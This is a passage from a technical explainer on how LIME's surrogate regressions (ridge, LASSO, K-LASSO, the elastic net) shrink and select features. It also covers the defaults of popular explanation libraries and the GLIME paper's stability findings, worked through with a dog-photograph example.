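$$\frac{d_i^2}{d_i^2 + \lambda}.$$

Ridge therefore shrinks the coefficients most in the directions where the data are least informative. With the correlation of 0.99 and $\lambda = 0.1$, it multiplies the sum of the two coefficients, which the data determine well, by 0.95, and their difference, which the data determine poorly, by 0.09. In the dog photograph, every direction has the same spread, 250, so ridge shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor.

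Hoerl and Kennard also proved that some $\lambda$ above zero always gives a smaller expected squared error than least squares. The error has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{d_i^2}{(d_i^2+\lambda)^2} \;+\; \lambda^2 \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{(d_i^2+\lambda)^2},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the true coefficient along direction $i$. The left-hand sum is the variance, which falls as soon as $\lambda$ leaves zero. The right-hand sum is the squared bias, which starts out flat because of the factor $\lambda^2$. A small enough penalty therefore removes more variance than it adds bias. Any $\lambda$ below $\sigma^2$ divided by the largest $\alpha_i^2$ is small enough.

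An analyst can't use the theorem to choose $\lambda$, because $\sigma^2$ and the $\alpha_i$ are unknown. Hoerl and Kennard suggested plotting the coefficients against $\lambda$ and picking a value at which they are stable and have plausible sizes and signs. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, later criticised several of the original claims and pointed out that a proposed $\lambda$ need not help.

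The theorem also requires noise, but a black-box model usually returns the same output for the same copy. If that model is exactly linear, as in the dog example, $\sigma^2$ is zero and any ridge penalty makes the coefficients less accurate. If it isn't linear, the interactions that the surrogate leaves out scatter the outputs around the fit, roughly as noise would.

Suppose the outputs in the dog example were scattered in this way with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we treat the scatter as independent noise, the best $\lambda$ would be about 0.18, which would shrink the coefficients by less than 0.1%. At $\lambda = 250$, the expected squared error would be about 350 times that of least squares. Ridge helps more when there are few samples and the surrogate fits badly. With 20 copies and a standard deviation of 0.4, the best $\lambda$ is about 2.8, which reduces both the coefficients and their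 expected squared error by 36%.

### LASSO and exact zeros

Ridge regression keeps every feature, so it never shortens an explanation. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) proposes LASSO, the "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", to drop features without the instability of subset selection, in which a small change in the data can change which features are selected.

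For uncorrelated features the solution takes only a few lines. Write $s$ for a feature's sum of squares, which is 250 here, and take a positive $b$. LASSO minimises

$$s(w - b)^2 + \lambda |w|.$$

For positive $w$ the slope of this expression is $2s(w-b) + \lambda$, which is zero at $w = b - \lambda/(2s)$. If $b$ is smaller than $\lambda/(2s)$, that point is negative and the slope formula no longer applies. The expression then rises in both directions from $w = 0$, so zero is the minimum. The case of a negative $b$ is a mirror image, and together they give

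$$w = \operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \tau,\, 0), \qquad \tau = \frac{\lambda}{2s}.$$

This rule is called soft thresholding. It moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount $\tau$ and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. With $\lambda = 25$, $\tau$ is 0.05, and the dog's coefficients become 0.35, 0.05 and 0.

LASSO sets the lawn's coefficient to exactly zero because a small coefficient would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the squared error. Raising the coefficient from 0 to a small number $\varepsilon$ lowers the squared error by about $2 \times 250 \times 0.02\,\varepsilon = 10\varepsilon$, but adds $25\varepsilon$ to the penalty. Ridge would add only $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than the reduction in error when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so it always gives the feature a nonzero coefficient, however weak the feature is.

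Tibshirani also gave a geometric explanation. One can minimise the squared error subject to a limit on the size of the coefficients instead of adding a penalty. For two features, LASSO's limit $|w_1| + |w_2| \le t$ defines a square with its corners on the axes, and ridge's limit $w_1^2 + w_2^2 \le t^2$ defines a disc. The solution is the point where the contours of the squared error, growing outwards from the least-squares solution, first touch the allowed region. They often touch the square at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The disc has no corners, so ridge rarely sets a coefficient to exactly zero.

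For just the head and the lawn, the least-squares solution is (0.40, 0.02), and the limit is set to 0.35. The error contours are circles because the two patches are uncorrelated, so each method chooses the point in its allowed region nearest to the least-squares solution. This is the corner (0.35, 0) of the square for LASSO and about (0.350, 0.017) on the disc for ridge regression.

Ridge and LASSO treat correlated features differently. With two features and positive least-squares coefficients, LASSO subtracts the same amount from each coefficient, whatever the correlation. Ridge pulls the coefficients of correlated features towards each other, which can increase the smaller one. In Tibshirani's example, the output is $6x_1 + 3x_2$. If the correlation is 0.9 and each feature is scaled so that its squares add up to 1, a ridge penalty of 0.1 changes the coefficients from 6 and 3 to about 5.0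 and 3.5. With three or more correlated features, LASSO can reverse the sign of a least-squares coefficient, so a word could count in favour of a prediction in one fit and against it in the other.

The effect of both penalties also depends on how often a feature is present. Suppose a column in a table keeps its original value in only 2% of 1,000 copies. Its sum of squares is 19.6 instead of 250. If it is uncorrelated with the others, ridge with $\lambda = 250$ multiplies its coefficient by 0.07 instead of 0.5. LASSO with $\lambda = 25$ has a threshold of 0.64 for this feature, so it would remove an effect as large as that of the dog's head. Scaling all features to the same variance before the fit, as Tibshirani does, makes each penalty treat common and rare features the same way.

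### Four explanations of one photograph

The methods give the following surrogates for the dog photograph. The surrogate in the bottom row uses only the two features with the largest coefficients, refitted by least squares.

| Fit | Head | Body | Lawn | Predicted score, full photograph | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 250$ | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
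| LASSO, $\lambda = 25$ | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Two features, refitted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.998 |

A user reading the least-squares fit would correctly conclude that masking the head lowers the score by 0.40. A user reading the ridge fit would expect a drop of only 0.20, but would still rank the patches correctly and see that the head matters four times as much as the body. If the software scales each bar chart to its longest bar, the two charts look identical. A ridge penalty of this strength is therefore harmless when the user only wants to rank the patches, but misleading when they want to know what would happen if a patch were missing.

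LASSO changes the proportions as well. Its user would think that the head matters seven times as much as the body, because subtracting 0.05 from both coefficients shrinks the smaller one by a larger fraction. The user might also conclude that the black-box model ignores the lawn, when the lawn has a small effect that the penalty sets to zero. The refitted version shows the right effect sizes for the features it includes, but its user could make the same mistake about the lawn.

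The choice of penalty for a prediction depends partly on whether the prediction relies on a few strong features or many weak ones. Tibshirani tested both cases on simulated data, with 20 noisy observations of eight correlated features. When all eight features had the same weak effect, the median squared error was 2.30 for ridge, 4.87 for the best version of LASSO, 6.50 for least squares and 9.05 for subset selection. When only one feature had an effect, and that effect was strong, the error was 0.64 for subset selection, 0.89 for LASSO, 2.89 for least squares and 3.53 for ridge.

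The assumptions built into the penalties help explain those results. Ridge corresponds to a bell-shaped Bayesian prior on the coefficients. LASSO corresponds to a prior that puts more probability both very close to zero and far from it. LIME cannot determine beforehand which prior fits a given prediction. A photograph classified by one distinctive object is close to the sparse case that LASSO assumes, and a judgement based on the overall texture of an image may be close to what ridge assumes.

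### The regularization path and K-LASSO

A LASSO user has to choose $\lambda$, which has no obvious meaning to someone who just wants a list of six words. Instead of choosing it directly, the user can follow the regularization path, which is the sequence of LASSO solutions as $\lambda$ falls from a very large value to zero. In the dog example, all coefficients are zero while $\lambda$ is above 200. The head enters at 200, the body at 50 and the lawn at 10. Every value of $\lambda$ from 10 up to 50 therefore selects the same two patches, the head and the body, although the head's coefficient varies from 0.30 to 0.38.

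*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) gives an efficient way to compute the LASSO path. The algorithm starts with every coefficient at zero and finds the feature most correlated with the output. It increases the size of that feature's coefficient, which reduces the feature's correlation with the remaining error, until a second feature is equally correlated with that error. It then moves both coefficients together, in the proportions that keep the two correlations equal, until a third feature matches them and joins the group. This procedure gives exactly the LASSO path if it is modified to drop a feature from the group when its coefficient returns to zero. The feature can rejoin later.

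Their main example used ten measurements to predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients. Body mass index entered first, then a blood-serum measurement, then blood pressure, then another serum measurement. The unmodified algorithm needed ten steps to reach the least-squares solution, and the LASSO version needed twelve because it removed one feature and later added it back. The unmodified algorithm required computation of the same order as a single least-squares fit.

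LIME's published procedure, which Ribeiro and colleagues call K-LASSO, selects K features along this LASSO path and then refits them by least squares. With K = 2, the dog explanation is 0.40 for the head and 0.10 for the body, wherever the procedure stops between 10 and 50. The refit removes the shrinkage, so the user gets a short list without LASSO's distorted proportions.

Efron and colleagues had already described this combination as a hybrid, which uses the path to choose the model but not to estimate its coefficients. They noted that refitting always improves the fit to the samples used, but not necessarily the true accuracy. In the diabetes data, refitting raised R² by only about 0.01 once the model had four or more features.

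The coefficients can change a lot even when R² changes little. In Tibshirani's prostate cancer data, LASSO and subset selection picked the same three predictors, but the coefficient for prostate weight was 0.10 under LASSO and 0.25 under subset selection, which fits the chosen predictors by least squares. Readers of the explanation see only the coefficients, so a least-squares refit matters to them even if it barely changes R².

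Refitting makes the explanation less stable. As a feature weakens, soft thresholding reduces its coefficient gradually to zero, whereas K-LASSO leaves the coefficient unshrunk until another feature replaces it in the selection. If a fourth patch in the dog photograph had an effect almost equal to the body's, one run could show the body at about 0.10 and omit the fourth patch, while a run with different random copies could do the reverse.

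### Best-subset selection

LIME's objective is to find the K features whose least-squares fit has the smallest error, and K-LASSO approximates the solution. This problem is called best-subset selection, and solving it directly means comparing every possible set of K features. There are about 540 billion ways to choose ten patches out of 72. Ribeiro and colleagues called the direct solution intractable and used the LASSO path as a shortcut, although newer solvers can find sparse surrogates exactly.

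The shortcut is exact when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Leaving out feature $j$ then increases the squared error by $s b_j^2$, so the best K features are those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. Soft thresholding adds features in the same order. In the dog example, K-LASSO, best-subset selection and keeping the two longest bars give the same explanation.

Best-subset selection and LASSO can give different results when features are correlated, and best-subset selection isn't always better. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) found on simulated data that best-subset selection often predicted worse than LASSO unless the signal was strong relative to the noise. It performed about as well as forward stepwise selection, which adds one feature at a time. The relaxed LASSO, which mixes LASSO's coefficients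 with refitted ones, matched the best method in every scenario. K-LASSO corresponds to using only the refitted coefficients. A surrogate for a nearly linear black-box model has very little noise, which favours refitting, but the comparison measured prediction accuracy, not whether a method had found the right features.

### Duplicated features

The penalties differ most clearly when two features carry the same information. Suppose the dog's head consists of two patches that are always masked together, and that their joint effect is 0.40. The samples then determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Under least squares, 0.40 and 0, 0.20 and 0.20, and even 5.40 and −5.00 fit equally well.

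Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that ridge always gives identical features equal coefficients. An equal split has the smallest sum of squares. For a total of 0.4, it is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, compared with $0.4^2 = 0.16$ when one feature has the whole coefficient. With $\lambda = 250$, each half of the head gets 0.13. Their total of 0.27 is more than the 0.20 for the undivided head, because splitting an effect reduces its ridge penalty.

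Equal splitting can hide a strong influence from anyone who reads only the largest coefficients. If the head consisted of ten identical patches, ridge would give each about 0.036, while the body would still have 0.05. An explanation that shows only the largest coefficient would then show the body and omit the head, even though the ridge surrogate properly captures the head's influence across the ten coefficients.

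LASSO penalizes $0.35 + 0$ and $0.20 + 0.15$ equally, because its penalty depends only on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With $\lambda = 25$, the coefficients for the two halves of the head must add up to 0.35, and any split of that total into two nonnegative coefficients is a solution. Which one the software returns depends on details of its algorithm, such as which column it processes first. A user who sees 0.35 for the left half of the head and 0 for the right half would wrongly conclude that the right half doesn't matter.

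Ryan Tibshirani (2012) showed in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* how much such solutions can differ. They all make the same predictions for the samples, and no feature can have a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in another. They can, however, include different features. In his example with five observations and ten features, one algorithm gave the fourth feature a coefficient of 0.497 and another gave it 0. He proved that the solution is unique with probability one when the features are drawn from a continuous distribution. This guarantee doesn't cover the 0/1 features that LIME uses, but their solution is unique if no feature column is a linear combination of the others.

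Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which adds both penalties:

$$E(w) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2.$$

The absolute-value penalty still produces exact zeros, and the squared penalty makes the solution unique and gives identical features equal coefficients. With $\lambda_1 = 25$ and $\lambda_2 = 50$, each half of the head gets a coefficient of 0.16. Because both penalties shrink the coefficients, Zou and Hastie then scale them back up, here to 0.19 each.

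For features that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie proved that the gap between two coefficients of the same sign is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. The square root is 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99 and 1.15 at one third, so the bound guarantees similar coefficients only when the features are nearly the same. Zou and Hastie were thinking of studies of thousands of genes, where a biologist wants to see the whole group of genes that act together. The same reasoning applies to an explanation if a user would rather see both halves of the dog's head than an arbitrary one.

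### How correlated LIME's samples are

LIME perturbs features independently, even when they are neighbouring halves of the same dog's head, so two features are hardly ever identical across the perturbed copies. Any correlation between them is accidental, and its size is typically one divided by the square root of the number of copies, or about 0.03 for 1,000 copies. Under these conditions, ridge has no groups of correlated features to share weight among, and LASSO has a unique solution. The choice between ridge and LASSO mostly affects the size of the coefficients and how many are zero.

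The presence of one word in LIME's samples is correlated with the presence of another, because LIME first draws how many words to delete. If the share of words kept is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two given words are both present in one third of the copies, compared with one quarter if they were independent. Every pair of words therefore has a correlation of about one third before the kernel weights are applied. Ridge will pull their coefficients together somewhat, but much less than it would for duplicate features.

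Having few samples is a more serious problem. Someone who pays for each call to a large black-box model might make only 50 copies of an image with 72 patches. Accidental correlations are then typically about 0.14 and often larger. There are also more coefficients than copies, so least squares has infinitely many solutions. Ryan Tibshirani notes that some feature always has a positive coefficient in one of these solutions and a negative coefficient in another. Zou and Hastie point out that LASSO can select at most as many features as there are samples. Ridge still gives a single answer that uses all 72 patches, though that answer depends heavily on the penalty.

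Drawing the neighbourhood from real data brings back the problem of correlated columns that Hoerl and Kennard addressed. In a table of patients, height and weight rise together, and so do many laboratory measurements. Copies that preserve these relationships avoid querying the black-box model on impossible patients, but they also make it harder to separate the effects of related columns. The penalty then strongly affects which columns get the credit, because ridge tends to share it among related columns while LASSO tends to give it to one of them.

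### When LASSO finds the right features

Correlation need not be extreme to mislead LASSO. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, asked when it will find exactly the relevant features, with the right signs, given enough data. They assumed that the output is a linear function of some of the features plus random noise. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition:

$$\big| C_{21}\, C_{11}^{-1} \operatorname{sign}(\beta_{(1)}) \big| \le 1 - \eta \quad \text{for some } \eta > 0.$$

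Here $C_{11}$ holds the correlations among the relevant features, $C_{21}$ those between irrelevant and relevant features, and $\beta_{(1)}$ the true non-zero coefficients. The inequality must hold separately for each irrelevant feature. Regressing that feature on the relevant ones gives one coefficient per relevant feature. Each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of that relevant feature's true effect, and the sum of these products must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu proved that the condition is sufficient and necessary, apart from a technical gap between "less than 1" and "less than 1 by a fixed margin".

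Their smallest example has two relevant features and a third that partly copies them:

$$x_3 = \tfrac{2}{3} x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3} x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3} e,$$

where $e$ is independent noise and all the variables have variance 1. If the output is $2x_1 + 3x_2$ plus noise, the total is $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and the condition fails. LASSO brings in $x_3$ first and never drops it, however much data there is. If the output is $-2x_1 + 3x_2$ plus noise, the total is 0, and a suitable $\lambda$ selects the right two features.

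Refitting does not fix this failure. Suppose a black-box model computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$ exactly and K is 2. The LASSO path selects $x_3$ and then $x_2$, and least squares gives them coefficients of 2.4 and 1.4. The explanation has an R² of 0.94, but its largest coefficient is for a feature that the black-box model doesn't use, and $x_1$ is missing. Best-subset selection would compare all three pairs and select $x_1$ and $x_2$, which fit perfectly. Perturbing the three features independently would also solve the problem, because $x_3$ would no longer carry information about the other two.

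Zhao and Yu give simpler conditions that guarantee success. The irrepresentable condition always holds if the features are uncorrelated, or if their correlations all stay below $1/(2q-1)$ by a fixed proportion, where $q$ is the number of relevant features. For six relevant patches the limit is 0.09. The typical accidental correlation in 1,000 copies is 0.03, but a few of the 2,556 pairs among 72 patches will exceed the limit. With 50 copies, many pairs will exceed it.

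Text meets the condition for a different reason. When $q$ features are relevant and all pairs of features have the same positive correlation $r$, the total for an irrelevant feature is at most $qr/(1 + (q-1)r)$, which is always below 1. With six relevant words and a correlation of one third, this bound is 0.75.

Real data are not this regular. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied the condition. With 32 features, 83% of the matrices satisfied it when four features were relevant, 22% when eight were, and 1.3% when 16 were. Real tables will have different correlations, but the trend is a reason not to use LASSO to select many features from a correlated neighbourhood. Selecting from such a neighbourhood is safer when the black-box model depends on very few features. If only one feature is relevant, the condition holds unless another feature is a perfect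 copy of it.

All of this assumes that there is a correct set of features for the surrogate to find. In the nonlinear "not bad" example, the unused words "This" and "is" keep their coefficients of −0.08 no matter how many samples LIME draws. LASSO drops the two words only if the penalty is strong enough, and K-LASSO drops them only if K is small enough.

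## Software: which regression the tools fit by default, and how strong its penalty is

Most people who explain a prediction with LIME never choose between least squares, ridge and LASSO, because the software fits one by default, usually ridge. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME instead describes K-LASSO, which selects features along the LASSO path and refits them by least squares.

### What each package fits

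The Python package LIME, by the method's inventors, fits a ridge regression unless the user passes another regression method. An R package of the same name also fits ridge, using glmnet, a library for penalised regression. The R package's source code from August 2022 sets the penalty, and tidymodels lists a newer development version, 0.5.4.9000, built in May 2026. The Python libraries Xplique and Muppet, the latter from Euranova, also default to ridge.

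LASSO is the default in Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, and in the R packages iml and localModel. The R packages also treat numerical columns differently from LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg note that iml does not divide these columns into ranges, and that localModel chooses the ranges separately for each input.

By default, the text explainer in ELI5 trains a logistic regression classifier with an elastic-net penalty, using scikit-learn's SGDClassifier. Its coefficients therefore describe changes in log-odds, not in probability.

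KernelExplainer, the version of KernelSHAP in the Python package SHAP, uses LASSO only to select features. It then computes the selected features' values by weighted least squares without a penalty. The `l1_reg` setting controls the selection, and since version 0.47 its default keeps ten features. Earlier versions selected features by an information criterion, and only if they had sampled less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Of all these defaults, SHAP's is the closest to K-LASSO. If an input has more than ten features, the default gives the rest a value of zero, though the full Shapley calculation might not.

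| Package | Version or date | Default surrogate | Default penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (Python) | code of April 2022 | ridge | λ = 1 |
| lime (R) | code of August 2022 | ridge | 2/n in glmnet's units, for n copies |
| Xplique | 1.1.0 | ridge | λ = 2 |
| Muppet (Euranova) | current documentation | ridge | λ = 1 |
| Captum | current source code | LASSO | α = 0.01 in scikit-learn's units |
| ELI5 (text) | 0.11.0 | logistic regression | elastic net |
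| SHAP KernelExplainer | 0.47 and later | least squares on selected features | none in the final fit |

### How the selection differs from K-LASSO

By default, the Python package uses forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, if K is at most 6. For a larger K, it fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest weights. According to the documentation, forward selection takes a lot of computation when K is large. Choosing ten patches out of 72 this way takes 675 regressions, whereas the other method takes one. The package uses the LASSO path only if the user selects it.

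The R package follows the same rule. Its manual, R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, describes both kinds of selection as using ridge regression, but the 2022 code sets the penalty to zero at that stage, so both use plain least squares. The package can also select features with a decision tree, but it still fits a ridge regression to the selected features as the surrogate.

In the Python package, K defaults to 10 for tables, so most explanations of tabular data use the largest-weights rule. For images the default is 100,000, which in practice keeps every patch. The display function then selects five patches, by default only ones that raise the score. A user who wants the published procedure has to set feature selection to the LASSO path and pass a least-squares regression for the final fit.

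For images the change makes little difference, because all three selection rules choose the same features when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For the dog photograph with K = 2, K-LASSO gives 0.40 for the head and 0.10 for the body, and the Python default gives 0.398 and 0.0996.

The rules can select different features when features are correlated. In Zhao and Yu's example, a third feature partly copies the two that the black-box model uses, and the LASSO path selects the copy first. Forward selection does too, because the copy is the best single predictor. The largest-weights rule selects the two correct features if the black-box model is exactly linear, since a fit with all three features gives the copy a coefficient of zero. But a user who asks for two features gets forward selection by default.

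The largest-weights rule ranks each feature by its absolute weight times the feature's value in the original input. With on/off features this value is always 1, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But if the user turns off the division into ranges, a column coded as 0 for this input scores zero, no matter how strongly the black-box model responds to it.

An experiment that runs the Python package with its defaults therefore tests ridge regression, even if the accompanying paper describes LIME as using LASSO.

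### A ridge penalty of 1 is usually negligible

The ridge penalty competes with a sum of squared errors that grows with the number of copies. With 1,000 equally weighted copies, each on/off feature has a sum of squares of 250 around its mean, so a penalty of 1 multiplies its coefficient by

$$\frac{250}{250+1} \approx 0.996.$$

Xplique's penalty of 2 would multiply each coefficient by 0.992. Muppet makes only 500 copies by default, so its penalty of 1 has the same effect. With only 50 copies, a penalty of 1 would shrink each coefficient by about 7%.

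The R package uses a much smaller penalty value, 2/n, but glmnet divides the sum of squared errors by 2n before adding the penalty, which gives the penalty more relative weight. glmnet also standardises the features and outputs. With 5,000 copies and outputs that vary by a few tenths, the shrinkage is still below 1%.

Garreau and von Luxburg compared the Python default, λ = 1, with λ = 0 and λ = 1,000. They explained a linear black-box model 100 times with 5,000 copies and a kernel width of 10. The results for λ = 1 were indistinguishable from those for λ = 0, but the coefficients were clearly smaller at λ = 1,000. This fits the formula, because each feature is on in a quarter of the copies, so its sum of squares is about 940 and a penalty of 1,000 cuts its coefficient roughly in half.

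The default penalty also has little effect with the default kernel for tables. The package sets the kernel's width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so even a copy in which every column has moved to another range keeps a weight of 0.41. For a table with ten columns, the penalty shrinks each coefficient by about 0.2%. Garreau and von Luxburg add that the penalty starts to matter when the kernel is narrow.

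### A LASSO penalty of 1 can erase everything

In scikit-learn, the machine-learning library that most of these packages rely on, the strength of both penalties is called alpha. The same number has very different effects in the two methods. Ridge adds its penalty to the sum of squared errors, but LASSO adds its penalty to half their average:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \Big(y_i - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z'_{ij}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|.$$

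Multiplying this by $2n$ gives $\lambda = 2n\alpha$ on the scale of the summed errors. With 1,000 copies, a LASSO alpha of 1 is a λ of 2,000. Because λ grows with the number of copies, drawing more of them doesn't weaken the LASSO penalty as it would a fixed ridge penalty.

There is a value of alpha above which LASSO must return an empty explanation. Start with all coefficients at zero and the intercept at the average output. A small change in $w_j$ reduces the error term at a rate equal to the size of the covariance between feature $j$ and the output, and raises the penalty at the rate $\alpha$. The coefficient therefore stays at zero unless the covariance is larger than $\alpha$. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most ½. So for on/off features and a black-box model that outputs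 probabilities,

$$|\operatorname{cov}(z'_j, y)| \le \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14,$$

and any alpha of 0.25 or more sets every coefficient to zero. The bound holds for correlated features too. It also holds with kernel weights, because scikit-learn's LASSO rescales them to an average of 1.

An older page of Captum's documentation, *LIME*, gives the default as alpha = 1.0. This is four times the limit, so every coefficient in an explanation of a probability would have been zero. Explanations of raw scores could still have nonzero coefficients, because those scores can vary by much more than 1. Captum's current source code uses 0.01.

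A penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$ is reasonable for strong effects. For uncorrelated patches that are each present in half the copies, LASSO subtracts $4\alpha = 0.04$ from the size of every coefficient and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. The dog photograph's coefficients become 0.36, 0.06 and 0, so the head seems to matter six times as much as the body instead of four times.

LASSO's penalty distorts the explanation more when a prediction needs many patches at once. For a detector that fires only when all five patches of a shape are visible, least squares gives each patch a coefficient of about 0.06, which LASSO reduces to 0.02. With six patches, the least-squares coefficients are 0.03, so LASSO sets them all to zero, leaving the explanation blank.

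Captum also makes only 25 copies by default, although its description of that setting lists 50. If the interactions that a linear surrogate leaves out scatter the outputs by 0.1, then with 25 copies a patch that has no effect typically gets a coefficient of 0.04 by chance, the same size as the threshold. About a third of such patches would keep a nonzero coefficient despite the penalty. An example in the documentation uses 200 copies for 16 features, which would reduce the typical chance coefficient to about 0.014.

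The kernel hardly matters in Captum. It has a width of 1 and uses the cosine distance between the original and altered inputs, and Captum replaces masked values with zeros by default. The distance then can't exceed 1, so an altered input's weight can't fall below about 0.61.

### GLIME: what happens when the kernel weights are tiny

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that a ridge penalty of 1 affects how stable LIME is, which would mean the penalty is not negligible. They explained the predictions of ResNet18, an image classifier, for 100 ImageNet photographs, and repeated each explanation with ten random seeds. For each pair of runs, they compared the 20 patches with the largest coefficients using the Jaccard index, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

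At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME scored only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. Two lists of 20 patches drawn at random from 40 would score about 0.33. The surrogates' R² was near zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Results for a second classifier, a small Swin Transformer, were similar.

Tan and colleagues blame the kernel weights. Their formula gives a copy with $m$ patches missing the weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, this is $e^{-16m}$, so a copy with one patch missing has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. If the image has 20 patches, a copy with half of them missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about one random copy in 50,000 has fewer than two patches missing, so a run with 1,000 copies will usually contain none. The weighted errors are then so small that the penalty of 1 outweighs them, and ridge pulls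 every coefficient almost to zero.

The formula overstates the problem slightly, because the kernel that Garreau and von Luxburg describe for the Python package has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator. With one patch missing, the weight is then $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. With ten missing, it is still only about $10^{-35}$.

Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the instability, though. If ridge multiplied every coefficient by the same tiny number, their order would stay the same and so would the top 20. Tan and colleagues' comparisons suggest that near-zero weights are another cause. Removing the penalty made LIME only slightly more stable at small widths, while giving all copies equal weight helped more. Tan and colleagues argue that removing the penalty helped so little because the near-zero weights leave too little information to determine all the coefficients.

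One can work out what the penalised fit does in this situation. The Python package always includes the original image among the samples, with a weight of 1, and does not penalise the intercept. The surrogate therefore matches the original prediction with its intercept. Each coefficient is then approximately

$$w_j \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i:\, z'_{ij} = 0} \pi_i\,\big(f(x) - y_i\big),$$

a weighted sum of the drops in score over the copies that lack patch $j$. Among 1,000 copies of an image with 20 patches, the nearest copy typically has three patches missing. Each further missing patch divides the weight by about 3,000, so the nearest copy decides almost everything. Its three missing patches get practically equal coefficients, of the order of $10^{-11}$, and lead the ranking if masking them lowered the score. Another seed produces a different nearest copy and so three different patches.

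A chart scaled to its longest bar would hide how small these numbers are. The surrogate's prediction for the original image would also look perfect, because the intercept reproduces it. LIME returns both this prediction and R², but only R² would show the failure here.

### Sampling nearby copies directly

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to draw nearby copies in the first place instead of drawing distant ones and giving them tiny weights. Because every missing patch multiplies the weight by the same factor, $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, one can get the same emphasis by keeping each patch independently with probability

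$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and weighting all copies equally. They call this version GLIME-Binomial. At a width of 1 it keeps each patch with probability 0.73, and at a width of 5 with probability 0.51, which is almost the same as ordinary LIME.

LIME and GLIME-Binomial converge to the same coefficients as the number of perturbed copies grows, but with fewer copies their coefficients differ because the penalty affects them differently. To match LIME's weighted problem exactly, GLIME-Binomial would have to divide the penalty by the average weight, which is about one millionth for 20 patches at a kernel width of 0.25. It keeps the penalty at its ordinary strength instead, so the fitting errors outweigh the penalty after far fewer copies than in LIME.

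Their convergence theorem gives numbers of copies that are enough to bring the coefficients within $\epsilon$ of the limit with probability $1-\delta$. For $d$ features, these are of the order of

$$\frac{d^5\, 2^{4d}\, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta} \;\text{ for LIME}, \qquad \frac{d^5\, e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta} \;\text{ for GLIME-Binomial}.$$

The first expression comes from the proof in the appendix. The main text states a larger one for LIME, with $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$. Even with the smaller expression, LIME's number of samples for 20 features is $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, times GLIME-Binomial's. Both numbers are sufficient, but the theorem does not prove that LIME needs so many. At a width of 0.25, both guarantees require more samples than anyone could run, because both contain the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, which is enormous at that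 width and also appears in Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for images.

In the experiments, the new methods were far more stable than LIME, giving consistent explanations with 200 to 400 copies at the width where LIME still scored 0.4 with over 2,000. With 1,024 copies, GLIME-Binomial had a Jaccard index of 0.998 at a width of 0.25, 0.77 at 0.5, 0.73 at 1 and 0.66 at 5.

The highest of these scores is suspect. At a width of 0.25, the formula keeps each patch with probability 0.9999999. If the experiment used that probability, 1,024 copies of an image with 50 patches would almost certainly all be identical to the original. A regression on identical copies cannot estimate any patch's effect, but it can return the same list every time because the software breaks ties the same way. The 0.77 at a width of 0.5 is more informative, since about 60% of the copies of a 50-patch image would be missing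 at least one patch.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of masking patches. Its Jaccard index with 1,024 copies was about 0.91 at all four widths. It also needs no fill colour for missing patches, whereas LIME's explanation depends on that colour. When Tan and colleagues tried six fills, including black, white and each patch's average colour, the Jaccard index for the single most important patch stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 copies. However, GLIME-Gauss describes how the black-box model responds to small changes in the image, which may differ from how it responds when a patch is masked.

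The GLIME paper also reports two tests, each with ten participants, in which people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, they rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and the averages were 3.37 for GLIME and 2.96 for LIME. For wrong predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and the averages were 3.42 for GLIME and 2.33 for LIME. If the LIME explanations used the same narrow kernel as the stability tests, the participants were comparing GLIME with surrogates that had almost no content.

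### The image default does not have this problem

Tan and colleagues correctly describe 0.25 as LIME's default width for images. But they report in their appendix that they used L2 (straight-line) distance, following a recommendation in the original LIME paper. The Python package uses cosine distance for images by default, and the width of 0.25 is meant for that distance.

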